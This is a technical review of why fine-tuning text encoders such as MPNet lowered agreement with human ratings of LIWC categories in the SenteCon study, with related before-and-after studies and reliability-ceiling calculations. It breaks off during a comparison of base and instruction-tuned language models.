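# Why fine-tuning a text encoder can lower its agreement with human judgements, and loss terms that might preserve it

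## Text encoders, fine-tuning and how agreement with people is measured

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Search engines and classifiers use embeddings because texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, which a computer can compare quickly. Researchers in psychology and the social sciences also use encoders to score texts on categories that people can understand, such as anger, family or money. An encoder usually comes already trained on large amounts of text. Users can then fine-tune it, which means training it further to do well at a particular task.

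Fine-tuning normally makes a text encoder better at the task it is trained on, but it can make the encoder worse at other things. In *SENTECON*, Lin and Morency (2023) found that an encoder's category scores matched people's ratings of the same sentences much less closely after fine-tuning than before. Why this happens and whether an extra term in the training objective could prevent it are open questions. Answering them requires knowing what an encoder computes and what "agreement with people" means.

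### From a sentence to an embedding

An encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every token's vector according to the tokens around it. As a result, "bright" has a different vector in a sentence about a lamp than in one about a student. MPNet, the encoder that Lin and Morency used, has about 109 million adjustable weights and produces vectors of 768 numbers.

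At this stage a long sentence still has more vectors than a short one, so pooling reduces them to a single vector of fixed length. Average pooling takes the mean of the token vectors, component by component, so a text of two tokens with the vectors (1, 4) and (3, 0) has the embedding (2, 2). First-token pooling keeps only the vector of a special marker at the start of every text. This works well only if training has taught the network to represent the meaning of the whole sentence in that vector. The general training of BERT, a widely used encoder from 2018, had not done so. According to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), the marker's vector made a worse embedding than the average before fine-tuning, and an only slightly worse one afterwards.

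The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products, and |u| is the length of u. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling every number in u doesn't change the result, because cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions. The same calculation gives a category score when one of the vectors represents a category instead of a text.

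### Pretraining, fine-tuning and auxiliary losses

Pretraining is the general training that comes first. Typically the network learns to fill in hidden words, which requires a lot of text but no human labels. As in all training of this sort, a loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to lower it.

To apply the encoder to a task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, a practitioner adds a task head. This is a small predictor that takes the embedding as input, often a single linear layer that produces one number per possible answer. The practitioner can then train only the head, keeping the encoder frozen, or fine-tune the encoder by training its weights as well.

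A frozen encoder gives a sentence the same embedding before and after training, so any readable category score based on that embedding also stays the same. Fine-tuning changes the embedding, and the score changes with it. An ordinary task loss has no term for category scores, so it doesn't penalize changes that improve the task predictions but spoil those scores.

Brief fine-tuning can substantially change an encoder's behaviour. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) did this to BERT with one pass over a million sentence pairs, which took less than twenty minutes. The label for each pair recorded whether the sentences contradict each other, whether one follows from the other, or neither. The task head received the two embeddings and the entry-by-entry difference between them.

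An auxiliary loss is a second term that gives training another aim besides the task:

total loss = task loss + weight × second term

The effect of the second loss term depends on what it measures and on its weight, which the experimenter chooses. Suppose the task loss is 0.40, the second term is 0.90 and the weight is 0.5, so the total loss is 0.85. A step that cuts the task loss to 0.35 but raises the second term to 1.10 would increase the total to 0.90, so training avoids it. With a weight of 0.1, the same step would lower the total from 0.49 to 0.46, so training favours it.

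Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, describe a working system called S3BERT. Its designers trained separate parts of the embedding to capture separate aspects of meaning, such as negation or number. They added a consistency loss to keep the overall similarity between two texts close to the original encoder's value.

### Lexicons and readable features

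The 768 numbers in an MPNet embedding have no names, so a psychologist who finds that one of them predicts depression learns nothing about depression. Researchers who want to relate the way people write to their health or behaviour therefore often use a lexicon, a list that assigns words to named categories. Lin and Morency cite studies of this kind that use social media posts to study signs of depression and the effects of psychiatric medication. Readable features are also useful in medicine because somebody may have to check why a model made a decision and whether it did so fairly.

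The best-known lexicon in psychology is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). Experts built it by hand, and its 2015 version sorts 6,548 words into 85 categories. 33 are grammatical, such as pronouns and articles, and 52 are topical, such as family, anger, money and death. Researchers score a text by counting how many of its words fall in each category.

Counting words from a lexicon is transparent but ignores context. "I am angry" and "I am not angry" get the same count for anger, and "bright" is counted the same way whether it describes a lamp or a student. An encoder takes context into account, which makes it appealing for scoring text on a lexicon's categories.

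### Correlation, with a small example

The usual measure of how well a model's scores match people's ratings is a correlation. Pearson's r compares how far each score lies from the average score with how far each rating lies from the average rating:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson's r is 1 when the scores rise in a straight line with the ratings, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when the scores fall in a straight line as the ratings rise. It does not depend on scale, so ratings from 0 to 2 can be compared with cosines. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree.

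In an invented example, the sentence "My sister slammed the door and left" has average ratings from a group of readers and scores from two encoders.

| Category | Human rating (0–2) | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Anger | 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Money | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The ratings average 1.0, so they deviate from their mean by 0.2, 0.8 and −1.0. Encoder A's scores average 0.30 and deviate by 0.10, 0.05 and −0.15. The products of the deviations add up to 0.21, and dividing by √(1.68 × 0.035) gives r = 0.87. The same steps give r = 0.33 for encoder B. Unlike encoder A, encoder B correctly scores anger highest, but it scores money above family in a sentence that has nothing to do with money. Spearman's ρ is 0.5 for both, since each encoder swaps one neighbouring pair in the ranking. Whether two encoders differ in their agreement with human ratings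 can therefore depend on the measure used.

Three categories are far too few for a stable correlation, and real studies use dozens of categories or hundreds of texts. Some compute the correlation across the categories within one text, as here, and others compute it across many texts for one category.

### Three different things called agreement

The example uses content ratings, in which people read one text and say how strongly it expresses each category. Lin and Morency collected ratings of this kind, and their encoder's agreement with those ratings fell after fine-tuning.

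Much of the literature on embeddings instead uses similarity ratings. People read two texts and rate how close they are in meaning, often from 0 to 5, and the model's score is the cosine between the two embeddings. Fine-tuning can greatly improve agreement with these ratings. Reimers and Gurevych compared encoders on seven such datasets, using Spearman's ρ because they had found Pearson's r badly suited to the task. BERT without fine-tuning averaged 0.55 with average pooling and 0.29 with first-token pooling. After fine-tuning on the million sentence pairs, the average was 0.75. The gain is not surprising, because the training labels describe how the meanings of two sentences relate, which is close to what the raters judged. These results are from 2019, but they show that fine-tuning does not lower every kind of agreement.

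A high similarity rating does not show what the two texts share. Two sentences may be rated similar because both are about a sister or because both are about a quarrel. Opitz and colleagues add that a similarity score can mix several things, including closeness of meaning, mere relatedness and relevance to a query.

In the third practice, people mark the words that justify a label, and researchers compare these with the words that most affect the model's output. They estimate each word's effect with an attribution method. One such method, integrated gradients, moves in small steps from an uninformative input to the actual text and adds up each token's contribution to the change in output. An encoder might rely on "slammed" when it scores a sentence for anger, as a human reader would, and still give the sentence a high score for money. Success on marked words or similarity ratings is therefore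 weak evidence that an encoder agrees with people's content ratings.

### Why disagreement among raters caps the correlation

People who read the same sentence do not give it the same rating. A standard statistical model, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out in detail, treats each rating as a sum of three parts:

rating = overall mean + true deviation of this text + error of this rater on this text

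The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between texts. If σ_t² is the variance of the true deviations and σ_e² the variance of the errors, then ICC = σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²). At 0.5, error contributes as much as the texts do. Averaging over k raters divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is higher:

R = σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²/k) = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

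Suppose a perfect model outputs the true value for every text. Its covariance with the averaged ratings is σ_t², because the raters' errors are unrelated to the true values. Dividing by the two standard deviations, σ_t and √(σ_t² + σ_e²/k), gives √R. Even a perfect model therefore has an expected correlation of only √R, which is the reliability ceiling. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the corresponding limit for data in which people disagree more about some items than about others. The ceiling is an expected value and is itself an estimate, so a model can score above it by chance in a small sample.

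In *SCRIBE*, a dataset by Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), 921 people rated how strongly properties such as motion or pleasantness apply to particular words. For words on their own, the ICC of a single rater was only 0.40. With eight raters, the formula gives R = 3.2 / 3.8 = 0.84 and a ceiling of 0.92. Scores from a group of language models correlated with the averaged ratings at 0.73, or about 80% of that ceiling. When the words appeared inside sentences, the single-rater ICC fell to between 0.24 and 0.27. People seem to agree less when they judge meaning in context, as they must when rating content.

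The number of raters matters a lot when individual ratings are noisy. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which concerns ratings of images, estimates a ceiling of 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

Another useful benchmark, lower than the ceiling, is how well a typical rater agrees with the others. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) measured this in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* by correlating each rater with the average of all the others. A model can beat this benchmark and still fall well short of the ceiling.

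Model scores are also noisy, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions can give somewhat different scores. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for this by lowering the ceiling to about √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the model). This matters for any study that compares one pretrained encoder with a single fine-tuned copy.

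Noise among the raters cannot by itself explain a drop after fine-tuning, because it shrinks every model's expected correlation by the same factor, √R, and a before-and-after comparison uses the same ratings. The noise does explain why no encoder's correlation gets near 1, and it makes small differences hard to detect.

### How well people do on the models' own tests

Human judgement looks even noisier when people do the tasks normally used to evaluate embedding models. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 16 datasets from a standard benchmark. They averaged 77.6 out of 100 and ranked fourth overall, while the best of 13 models averaged 80.1.

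In the emotion dataset, two annotators sorted 48 short posts into six emotions and chose the same one only 52% of the time. Their κ was 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People matched the dataset's official labels 45.8% of the time, and the best model matched them 75.4% of the time (the figure in the paper's tables; its running text gives 87.1%). Some of the official labels are plainly odd. For example, one post labelled "joy" is by a writer who feels cheated because a partner plays games all day while the writer supports the family. Agreement on similarity ratings was better but still not good. On one widely used set, the two annotators' ratings correlated at 0.58.

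El Assadi and colleagues conclude that models which beat people on such data have mostly learnt to reproduce the annotators' habits. This is plausible for the emotion posts but less convincing as a general rule, because models also clearly beat people at ordering news documents by relevance (98.8 against 85.2 on one dataset), where the annotators agreed closely (0.80 on the same dataset). But if the emotion case is typical of subjective labels, an encoder fine-tuned on them could gain accuracy by learning conventions that other readers do not share.

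The human results come from a small sample. Each task had between 20 and 50 items, with two annotators for English and one for other languages, all of them men aged 20 to 35 and co-authors of the paper. The 95% confidence interval for the human score on the emotion posts is wide, from 32.6 to 59.7, but the best model's score lies outside it.

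## The annotation study in which fine-tuning lowered agreement

Lin and Morency had a much larger set of human judgements, with six raters for every item and 31,200 ratings in all. They collected the ratings to test SenteCon, their method for turning an embedding into scores on readable categories. The finding that agreement fell after fine-tuning was a by-product of that test, and they did not run further experiments to explain it.

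### From word lists to category scores

SenteCon keeps a lexicon's categories but replaces the word counts with similarities between embeddings. For each category, the encoder first embeds every word on the lexicon's list separately. The average of these embeddings is the category centroid. The encoder then embeds the new sentence, and the category score is the cosine between the sentence and the centroid:

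centroid of c = (1/N) × Σ e(w), summed over the N words w in category c

score of s on c = cos(e(s), centroid of c)

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with "sister" at (4, 1), "father" at (2, 1), "cash" at (1, 2) and "debt" at (1, 4). The family centroid is (3, 1) and the money centroid is (1, 3). A sentence with the embedding (2, 1) has a cosine similarity of 7/√50 = 0.99 with family and 5/√50 = 0.71 with money. With MPNet and LIWC's 52 topical categories, the same steps turn a sentence's 768 unlabelled embedding values into 52 scores, one for each named category.

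SenteCon has no weights of its own to train, so a score depends only on the lexicon and the encoder. Fine-tuning the encoder leaves the word lists unchanged but moves both the sentence's embedding and the centroids, because SenteCon recomputes the centroids with the new weights.

Lin and Morency represent each category by isolated words, although the aim is to score sentences. They reason that a word's embedding reflects all the contexts in which the word appeared during pretraining, so the average embedding of a category's words roughly represents all the sentences that contain them. A second version, SenteCon+, uses actual sentences from a reference corpus, a collection of unlabelled texts from the same domain as the new ones. Every text that contains at least one of a category's words counts towards that category's centroid, so "My sister lent me cash" would count towards both family and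 money.

The reference corpus has to match the domain closely. Lin and Morency tried four reference corpora with MiniLM, a smaller encoder, on MELD, a dataset of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. Using lines from MELD itself raised accuracy at predicting a line's emotion label from 50.7% to 55.5%. The other three corpora, which were phone conversations, newspaper summaries and medical abstracts, all gave slightly lower accuracy than no reference corpus.

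Like ordinary lexicons, SenteCon+ ignores negation when it builds its centroids. "I am not angry" contains an anger word, so it counts towards the anger centroid. Lin and Morency expect this to have little effect because few sentences are negated.

The embedding of the new sentence depends on context, and they checked that this carries over to the category scores. They took five words with two common meanings each and labelled which meaning applied in each line where the word occurred. The category scores for "bright" in context had an average similarity of 0.69 to those of synonyms for the right meaning (such as "clever" when it meant intelligent), and 0.61 to those of synonyms for the wrong one. The difference had the same direction for "hard", "dull", "dark" and "cool", and was statistically significant for all five words.

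### How people rated the sentences

For the human test, Lin and Morency drew 100 lines at random from MELD and recruited raters on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. The raters had to be fluent in English and nationals of the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia or Canada. They saw one line at a time and rated how far it expressed each category in a set, on a scale from 0 to 2. A 0 meant they could imagine no scenario in which the speaker was expressing the category, a 1 meant they could imagine at least one, and a 2 meant the most natural reading of the line clearly expressed it.

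Rating 52 categories in one sitting would be tiring, so Lin and Morency split the categories into five sets and the lines into five batches of 20. Six people rated each combination of set and batch, which gives 100 × 52 × 6 = 31,200 ratings. The human score for a line and a category is the average of its six ratings. The 52 scores for one line can therefore come from five different groups of people. If one group rates more generously than the others, its categories will seem more strongly expressed than they are.

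The average ICC was 0.686 (95% confidence interval 0.606 to 0.746), and the ICCs for the five sets of categories ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. If 0.686 is the reliability of the six raters' average, the reliability ceiling is √0.686 = 0.83. If it is the reliability of a single rater, the six raters' average is more reliable and the ceiling is about 0.96. Both ceilings are far above the correlations the methods typically reached. The ceiling is probably lower for a line like "What?", which hardly expresses any category, because more of the variation in its ratings is noise.

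The scale's middle point means that a rater can imagine a scenario in which the category applies, not that the category is moderately strong. About 42% of MELD's lines have fewer than five words, and a short line out of context could fit many scenarios. An average rating near 1 may therefore mean that a line is ambiguous rather than mildly angry or sad.

### Agreement before and after fine-tuning

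For each line, Lin and Morency computed Pearson's r between the 52 human scores and the 52 scores from each of six methods. Two methods count words. Plain LIWC counts only the words on its lists, and LIWC+word2vec also counts words whose embeddings are close to those of the listed words. The other four are SenteCon and SenteCon+, each with the pretrained MPNet and with an MPNet fine-tuned on MELD.

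Both versions of SenteCon matched the human ratings significantly better than either of the word counts, which ignore context, when they used the pretrained encoder, but significantly worse when they used the fine-tuned one. SenteCon and SenteCon+ did not differ significantly from each other with either encoder.

Lin and Morency plot the results for all 100 lines and print the individual correlations for ten lines chosen at random. The averages for those ten are as follows.

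| Method | All ten lines | Without two doubtful lines |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC word count | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| LIWC+word2vec | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| SenteCon, pretrained | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| SenteCon+, pretrained | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| SenteCon, fine-tuned | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| SenteCon+, fine-tuned | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The doubtful lines are "It's really sweet and—and tender." and "Tell her to wear her own earrings." Both have a correlation of 0.260 for fine-tuned SenteCon and 0.003 for fine-tuned SenteCon+, but their values for the other four methods all differ. Two unrelated sentences are very unlikely to match to three decimals twice, so this is probably a copying error. Without these lines, the order is broadly the same, with the pretrained encoder first, the word counts next and the fine-tuned encoder last.

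The effect of fine-tuning varied a lot between lines. For "My first time with Carol was…", SenteCon's correlation fell from 0.456 to −0.041. For "This is totally your fault!" it fell from 0.663 to 0.465, which is still about as good as the word count's 0.453. For "What?" it rose from −0.054 to 0.223, while SenteCon+'s fell from 0.251 to −0.129.

A change in one line means little, because a correlation over 52 independent categories has a standard error of about 0.14. The real error is larger, since LIWC's categories overlap (anger is part of negative emotion, for example). But the correlation fell in nine of the ten lines for each version of SenteCon. The average drop over all ten lines was 0.18 for SenteCon and 0.25 for SenteCon+.

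The ten examples show less clearly whether fine-tuned SenteCon does worse than a plain word count. It beat the count in four of the ten lines, and its average is only 0.05 lower. The evidence that it does worse is the significance test on all 100 lines.

The tests compare the methods line by line, so they show that the difference between these two particular encoders would probably appear on other MELD lines too. They do not measure how much the result would vary between fine-tuning runs.

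### What fine-tuning gained

Lin and Morency also measured how well the category scores predict the labels of several datasets. For each dataset, they trained one linear layer on the 52 LIWC scores and, for comparison, another on MPNet's full embedding. SST contains sentences from film reviews, IMDb contains whole film reviews, and MOSI contains video clips of people giving opinions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, except for MOSI, where it shows R², the share of the variance in the ratings that the predictions explain. Each cell lists the result for the pretrained encoder first, then the fine-tuned one.

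| Task | SenteCon | SenteCon+ | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELD emotion | 47.7 → 57.2 | 54.6 → 59.9 | 58.9 → 59.8 |
| MELD sentiment | 57.6 → 68.1 | 61.6 → 68.1 | 65.0 → 67.8 |
| SST | 86.5 → 93.4 | 88.0 → 93.2 | 89.5 → 93.4 |
| IMDb | 84.2 → 95.1 | 86.3 → 95.0 | 89.2 → 95.1 |
| MOSI (R²) | 0.505 → 0.672 | 0.487 → 0.673 | 0.482 → 0.694 |

After fine-tuning, 52 named scores predict almost as well as all 768 numbers. Lin and Morency consider this a major advantage of the method, because a linear layer on named scores shows a researcher how each category relates to the outcome. But a large weight on the family score is informative only if the score measures what readers would call family. The human test weakens the argument, because the scores as a whole match readers' judgements less well after fine-tuning.

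The SenteCon paper suggests using SenteCon+ with the pretrained encoder rather than the fine-tuned one where human agreement is a priority, as in healthcare and psychology. This lowers performance by 6.5 percentage points on MELD sentiment and 5.2 on SST.

The MELD emotion results also give evidence about where the gain came from. Fine-tuning the encoder improved the full embedding's accuracy by only 0.9 points, which could be chance on 2,610 test lines, but it improved SenteCon's by 9.5 points. Before fine-tuning, SenteCon's accuracy was slightly below the 48.1% that a model would score by always choosing the most common label.

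So the pretrained embedding already contained nearly all the usable information about emotion, and fine-tuning mainly made it available in the category scores. A score could then help predict emotion for reasons unrelated to its name, which is one possible explanation for the loss of agreement. The pattern was similar but weaker on MELD sentiment, SST and IMDb. On MOSI, the full embedding gained more than the category scores did.

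### Which encoder and which labels

Lin and Morency identify their encoder as MPNet and cite the original 2020 model, but the software library they released with SenteCon uses a later version called all-mpnet-base-v2. Other developers had already trained this version to place sentences with similar meanings close together. *Computing Embeddings*, a guide to the widely used open-source library Sentence Transformers, uses all-mpnet-base-v2 as its example of a model ready to produce sentence embeddings.

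A later paper supports the suspicion that the experiments also used this version, but doesn't confirm it. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024), Lin, Morency and Eli Ben-Michael use both SenteCon and MPNet embeddings, and their MPNet is all-mpnet-base-v2. They suggest that its extra training on sentence-level tasks may be why its embeddings behaved differently from those of BERT and RoBERTa, although all three produce vectors of the same size.

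If the "pretrained" encoder was all-mpnet-base-v2, it had already been fine-tuned once, which had made its cosines a good measure of similar meaning. SenteCon's scores are cosines, so training on MELD may have undone some of that earlier fine-tuning. The human test would then be comparing two kinds of fine-tuning. It would be weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the cosines of an encoder with only general pretraining would have been a worse measure to begin with, leaving less for training on MELD to undo.

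It is also unclear which labels the encoder learnt before the human test, as Lin and Morency describe it as fine-tuned on MELD, which has both emotion and sentiment labels. Annotators assigned the emotion labels with the video available, so a label for "What?" can depend on the actor's face and tone of voice. The raters on Prolific saw only the text, so the fine-tuning labels and the human ratings record judgements of partly different things.

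Training was fairly long, with up to 15 passes through MELD's 9,989 training lines. Lin and Morency kept the version with the lowest loss in cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of the data held back from training. If the 100 rated lines are a random sample of the whole dataset, about 73 of them were among the training lines. Fine-tuning acts directly on the embeddings of those lines, so the drop in agreement might be smaller for new text.

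The human test covers one encoder, one dataset and one lexicon. In the accuracy tests, Lin and Morency also used Empath, a partly automatic lexicon with 194 categories, and four other pretrained encoders. SenteCon reached 65.4% on MELD sentiment with a pretrained BERT, close to the 68.1% it reached with a fine-tuned MPNet and well above the 57.6% with a pretrained MPNet. If category scores that predict labels well tend to agree less with people, BERT's scores should agree poorly with people even without fine-tuning. The existing ratings would be enough to check this, but the published comparison includes only MPNet.

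### Categories that score high in almost every line

Another problem is that the study measures agreement by computing each correlation across the categories within one line. People probably rate some categories, such as social matters or a focus on the present, high in most lines of dialogue, and others, such as death or religion, close to zero in nearly all of them. A method can score well by matching this general profile, even if it cannot tell one line from another.

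Suppose people rate a line 1.8 on present focus, 0.2 on family and 0.0 on death. A useless method that gives every line the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 would correlate with those ratings at r = 0.91. It would do about as well on any line with a similar profile.

A large part of each SenteCon score has little to do with the particular category. In an example distributed with the software, the sentence "this is a test" gets 0.36 on writing and 0.32 on office, which makes sense, but also 0.28 on ocean and 0.27 on wedding. Pearson's r doesn't depend on the overall level or spread of the scores, so small differences among similar scores can strongly affect it. If fine-tuning slightly raised the ocean score and lowered the social score for every line, the correlations could fall sharply even though the encoder still ranked the lines correctly within each category.

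There are two possible explanations for the drop. Fine-tuning may have shifted each category's average score, in which case subtracting that average, taken over many lines, would restore most of the agreement without a new loss term. Or it may have made the scores less accurate at identifying which lines express a category, which subtracting averages would not fix. The published correlations each combine both effects, but computing the correlation across lines separately for each category would distinguish them.

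The software's documentation recommends standardizing each category's scores over the texts before using them for prediction, which removes differences between categories in their usual level. The human test, as Lin and Morency describe it, omits this step and compares the ratings with the unstandardized scores.

### The proposed loss and later work

Lin and Morency list the drop in agreement first among the limitations of their method. They write, "It is not immediately obvious why this should be the case." They call for research into the cause and into whether an encoder can gain accuracy without losing agreement with people, "possibly through a secondary loss term that prioritizes human agreement". They do not give a formula or weight for this term, or report an experiment with it.

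Since Lin and Morency published the study in July 2023, *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* has used SenteCon in a method for estimating how one feature of a text affects an outcome when the rest of the text stays the same. In a test on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, SenteCon with Empath gave the estimate closest to the result of a clinical trial. The uncertainty was large, though, and the confidence intervals for every way of representing the posts included zero. The paper has no new comparison with human category ratings, so it adds no evidence on whether fine-tuning lowers agreement.

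Lin's *CV*, dated April 2026, lists more than 3,400 downloads of the SenteCon library. The later papers in the CV are mostly about causal inference, and none is about the drop in agreement or the proposed loss. No one else is known to have replicated the human test, either with MPNet or a newer encoder.

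## Other before-and-after comparisons with human judgements

Several other studies have compared a model with human data before and after further training, and agreement rose in some cases and fell in others. None of these studies used ratings of named categories, so while they can show whether further training generally lowers a model's agreement with human judgement, they cannot show whether it would do so on SenteCon's 52 categories.

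### Training on entailment

The largest rise came when Reimers and Gurevych fine-tuned BERT on their million entailment pairs, which are sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. BERT's average correlation with similarity ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.75, with gains of between 0.13 and 0.32 on each of the seven datasets.

Part of this gain only brought BERT level with GloVe, an older set of word vectors that gives each word the same vector in every context and averaged 0.61 on the same datasets. For one of the seven datasets, Reimers and Gurevych also trained BERT directly on human similarity ratings of other pairs. The correlation was 0.46 for untuned BERT, 0.77 after entailment training and 0.85 after training on the ratings. Entailment training therefore gave about 80% of the gain from direct training, although its labels record no degrees of similarity.

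Their results also include a case in which entailment training seems to have hurt. InferSent is an earlier sentence encoder that trains a new network on entailment pairs, with GloVe vectors as input. It did better than a plain average of GloVe vectors on the seven similarity datasets (0.65 against 0.61), but worse on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty (0.27 against 0.34). To count as similar there, two arguments had to make the same claim and give the same reasons for it, and entailment labels do not cover reasons. This is only roughly a before-and-after comparison, because InferSent is not a fine-tuned copy of GloVe.

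Even direct training on the argument ratings carried over poorly to new topics. BERT reached 0.74 when its training and test pairs covered the same topics, but only 0.51 on a topic it had not seen. A simple measure of weighted word overlap, not trained on the ratings, reached 0.43.

In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) used encoders to judge machine translations. Their method matches each token of a translation with the most similar token of a reference translation, and vice versa, then combines the cosine similarities into one score. They compared the scores with human ratings of 560 translations into English from each of seven languages. The table averages their correlations across the seven languages.

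| Encoder and further training | Before | After | Languages with a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, entailment | 0.759 | 0.764 | 5 of 7 |
| BERT-base, entailment | 0.717 | 0.732 | 7 of 7 |
| BERT-base, paraphrases | 0.711 | 0.690 | 0 of 7 |

The two BERT rows start from different values because Zhang and colleagues gave rare words more weight in the first. They recommend an entailment-tuned RoBERTa for English, but the gain is very small, and with 560 translations a single correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.02. The software supports about 130 encoders, and its project page, PyPI's *BERTScore*, still lists an entailment-tuned model, now a version of the newer DeBERTa, as the one that agrees best with human evaluation.

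The drop after paraphrase training is harder to explain, since deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing seems very similar to judging a translation. Fine-tuning may not have caused the drop, because the paraphrase-tuned BERT is also case-sensitive, while the untuned one is not.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' tests shows that paraphrase training can fail to teach a distinction, even with correct labels, if the examples rarely require it. A BERT trained to recognise duplicate questions had an AUC of 0.96 on that task. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On pairs that shared nearly all their words but often differed in meaning, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York, its AUC was 0.35. It had apparently learnt to rely on shared words, which works for ordinary questions. BERTScore,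 with no paraphrase training, scored 0.69 on the same pairs. When the training data included such scrambled pairs, the trained BERT reached 0.83.

These comparisons probably understate the effect of fine-tuning on an encoder's final output, which SenteCon uses. Zhang and colleagues took each encoder's embeddings from the layer that had agreed best with human ratings on an earlier dataset, such as layer 9 of 12 for BERT-base. Agreement dropped clearly in the last layers of all their encoders.

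### Training an encoder to notice negation

In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) report the fall in agreement with human judgements that most resembles Lin and Morency's. They fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder in the SenteCon library, because it gave a sentence and its negation nearly the same embedding. Most of the roughly 62,000 training examples paired a sentence with either a paraphrase or a negated version, and the loss moved paraphrases closer and negations further away. They called the fine-tuned model NegMPNet.

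The training did what they wanted. On a test that inserts errors into translations, a measure of the encoder's sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65. But its average score on ten datasets of human similarity ratings fell from 80.28 to 77.58, where 100 would be a perfect correlation. Other abilities changed more:

| Type of task (number of datasets) | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|
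| Classification (12) | 65.07 | 70.83 |
| Similarity ratings (10) | 80.28 | 77.58 |
| Clustering (11) | 43.69 | 38.45 |
| Retrieval (20) | 43.10 | 36.12 |

As in the SenteCon study, label prediction improved while agreement with people fell. The fall is much smaller here, but probably larger than the variation between training runs. When Reimers and Gurevych trained BERT ten times on similarity ratings, its score varied by only about 0.2 points, although another encoder might vary more.

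Anschütz and colleagues conclude that their training did not harm the general quality of the embeddings. That seems too generous, since the retrieval score fell by seven points.

Their error test suggests that agreement fell because the encoder became less sensitive to names. Sensitivity to a wrong name in a translation fell from 0.12 to 0.04, and to a missing name from 0.07 to 0.02. A sentence, its paraphrase and its negation normally contain the same names, so an encoder can tell the paraphrase from the negation without using the names. People comparing two sentences would notice if one was about a different person.

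### Text encoders in an image generator

In *Trade-offs in Fine-tuned Diffusion Models Between Accuracy and Interpretability*, Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2, which generates images from text, on more than 160,000 chest X-rays and their radiology reports. They compared a version in which they trained both the text encoder and the image network with one in which they froze the text encoder and trained only the image network.

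The generator computes how strongly each word affects each part of the image, so the word for a disease gives a map of where the model places that disease. Dombrowski and colleagues compared these maps with boxes that radiologists had approved. The results below are averages over five runs.

| Measure | Trained text encoder | Frozen text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for points inside the box | 54% | 79% |
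| Strongest point lies inside the box | 10% | 45% |

The trained encoder gave more realistic images, but its maps were little better than guessing. They often highlighted ribs or the spine, which are unrelated to the disease. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC was 58.5% before any fine-tuning, 45% with the trained encoder and 86% with the frozen one. The model still learned about X-rays with the encoder frozen, because the image network could adapt to the fixed embeddings.

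Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that learning the text embeddings and the images together was too difficult. They also fine-tuned the generator on everyday photographs, which resemble its original training data. The trained encoder's maps got much worse at first and then improved, but the generator without fine-tuning still produced the best maps. The damage may therefore be greater when the new texts differ a lot from those the encoder already knows. This may matter less in the SenteCon study, where the lines from *Friends* are ordinary English.

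This study has the clearest comparison between a frozen and a trained encoder, but its human data are regions of images. The maps also depend on the image network, so they do not directly measure what the text encoder has lost.

### Two studies of language models that seem to disagree

Developers make chatbots in a similar way, by taking a base model that has learned to continue text and post-training it to follow instructions, answer helpfully or reason step by step. Two recent studies tested whether post-training makes models more or less human-like and reached opposite conclusions.

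Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open models on 128 everyday objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more similar to a third. From the answers they built a map of the objects in 30 dimensions, with similar objects close together. They then rotated, scaled and shifted it to fit a map based on 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people, and measured the fit as R²:

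R² = 1 − (squared distances left between the maps) / (total squared spread of the human map)

Instruction-tuned models fitted the human map significantly better (t = 5.11), and instruction tuning was still the strongest predictor after allowing for size and other features. The result was similar for 213 emotion words. The full ranking includes 17 base models alongside their post-trained versions. R² rose in 14 of these pairs and fell in three, which were older or very small models. The median change was 0.13. R² rose from 0.36 to 0.49 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.14 to 0.46 for Gemma 3 27B.

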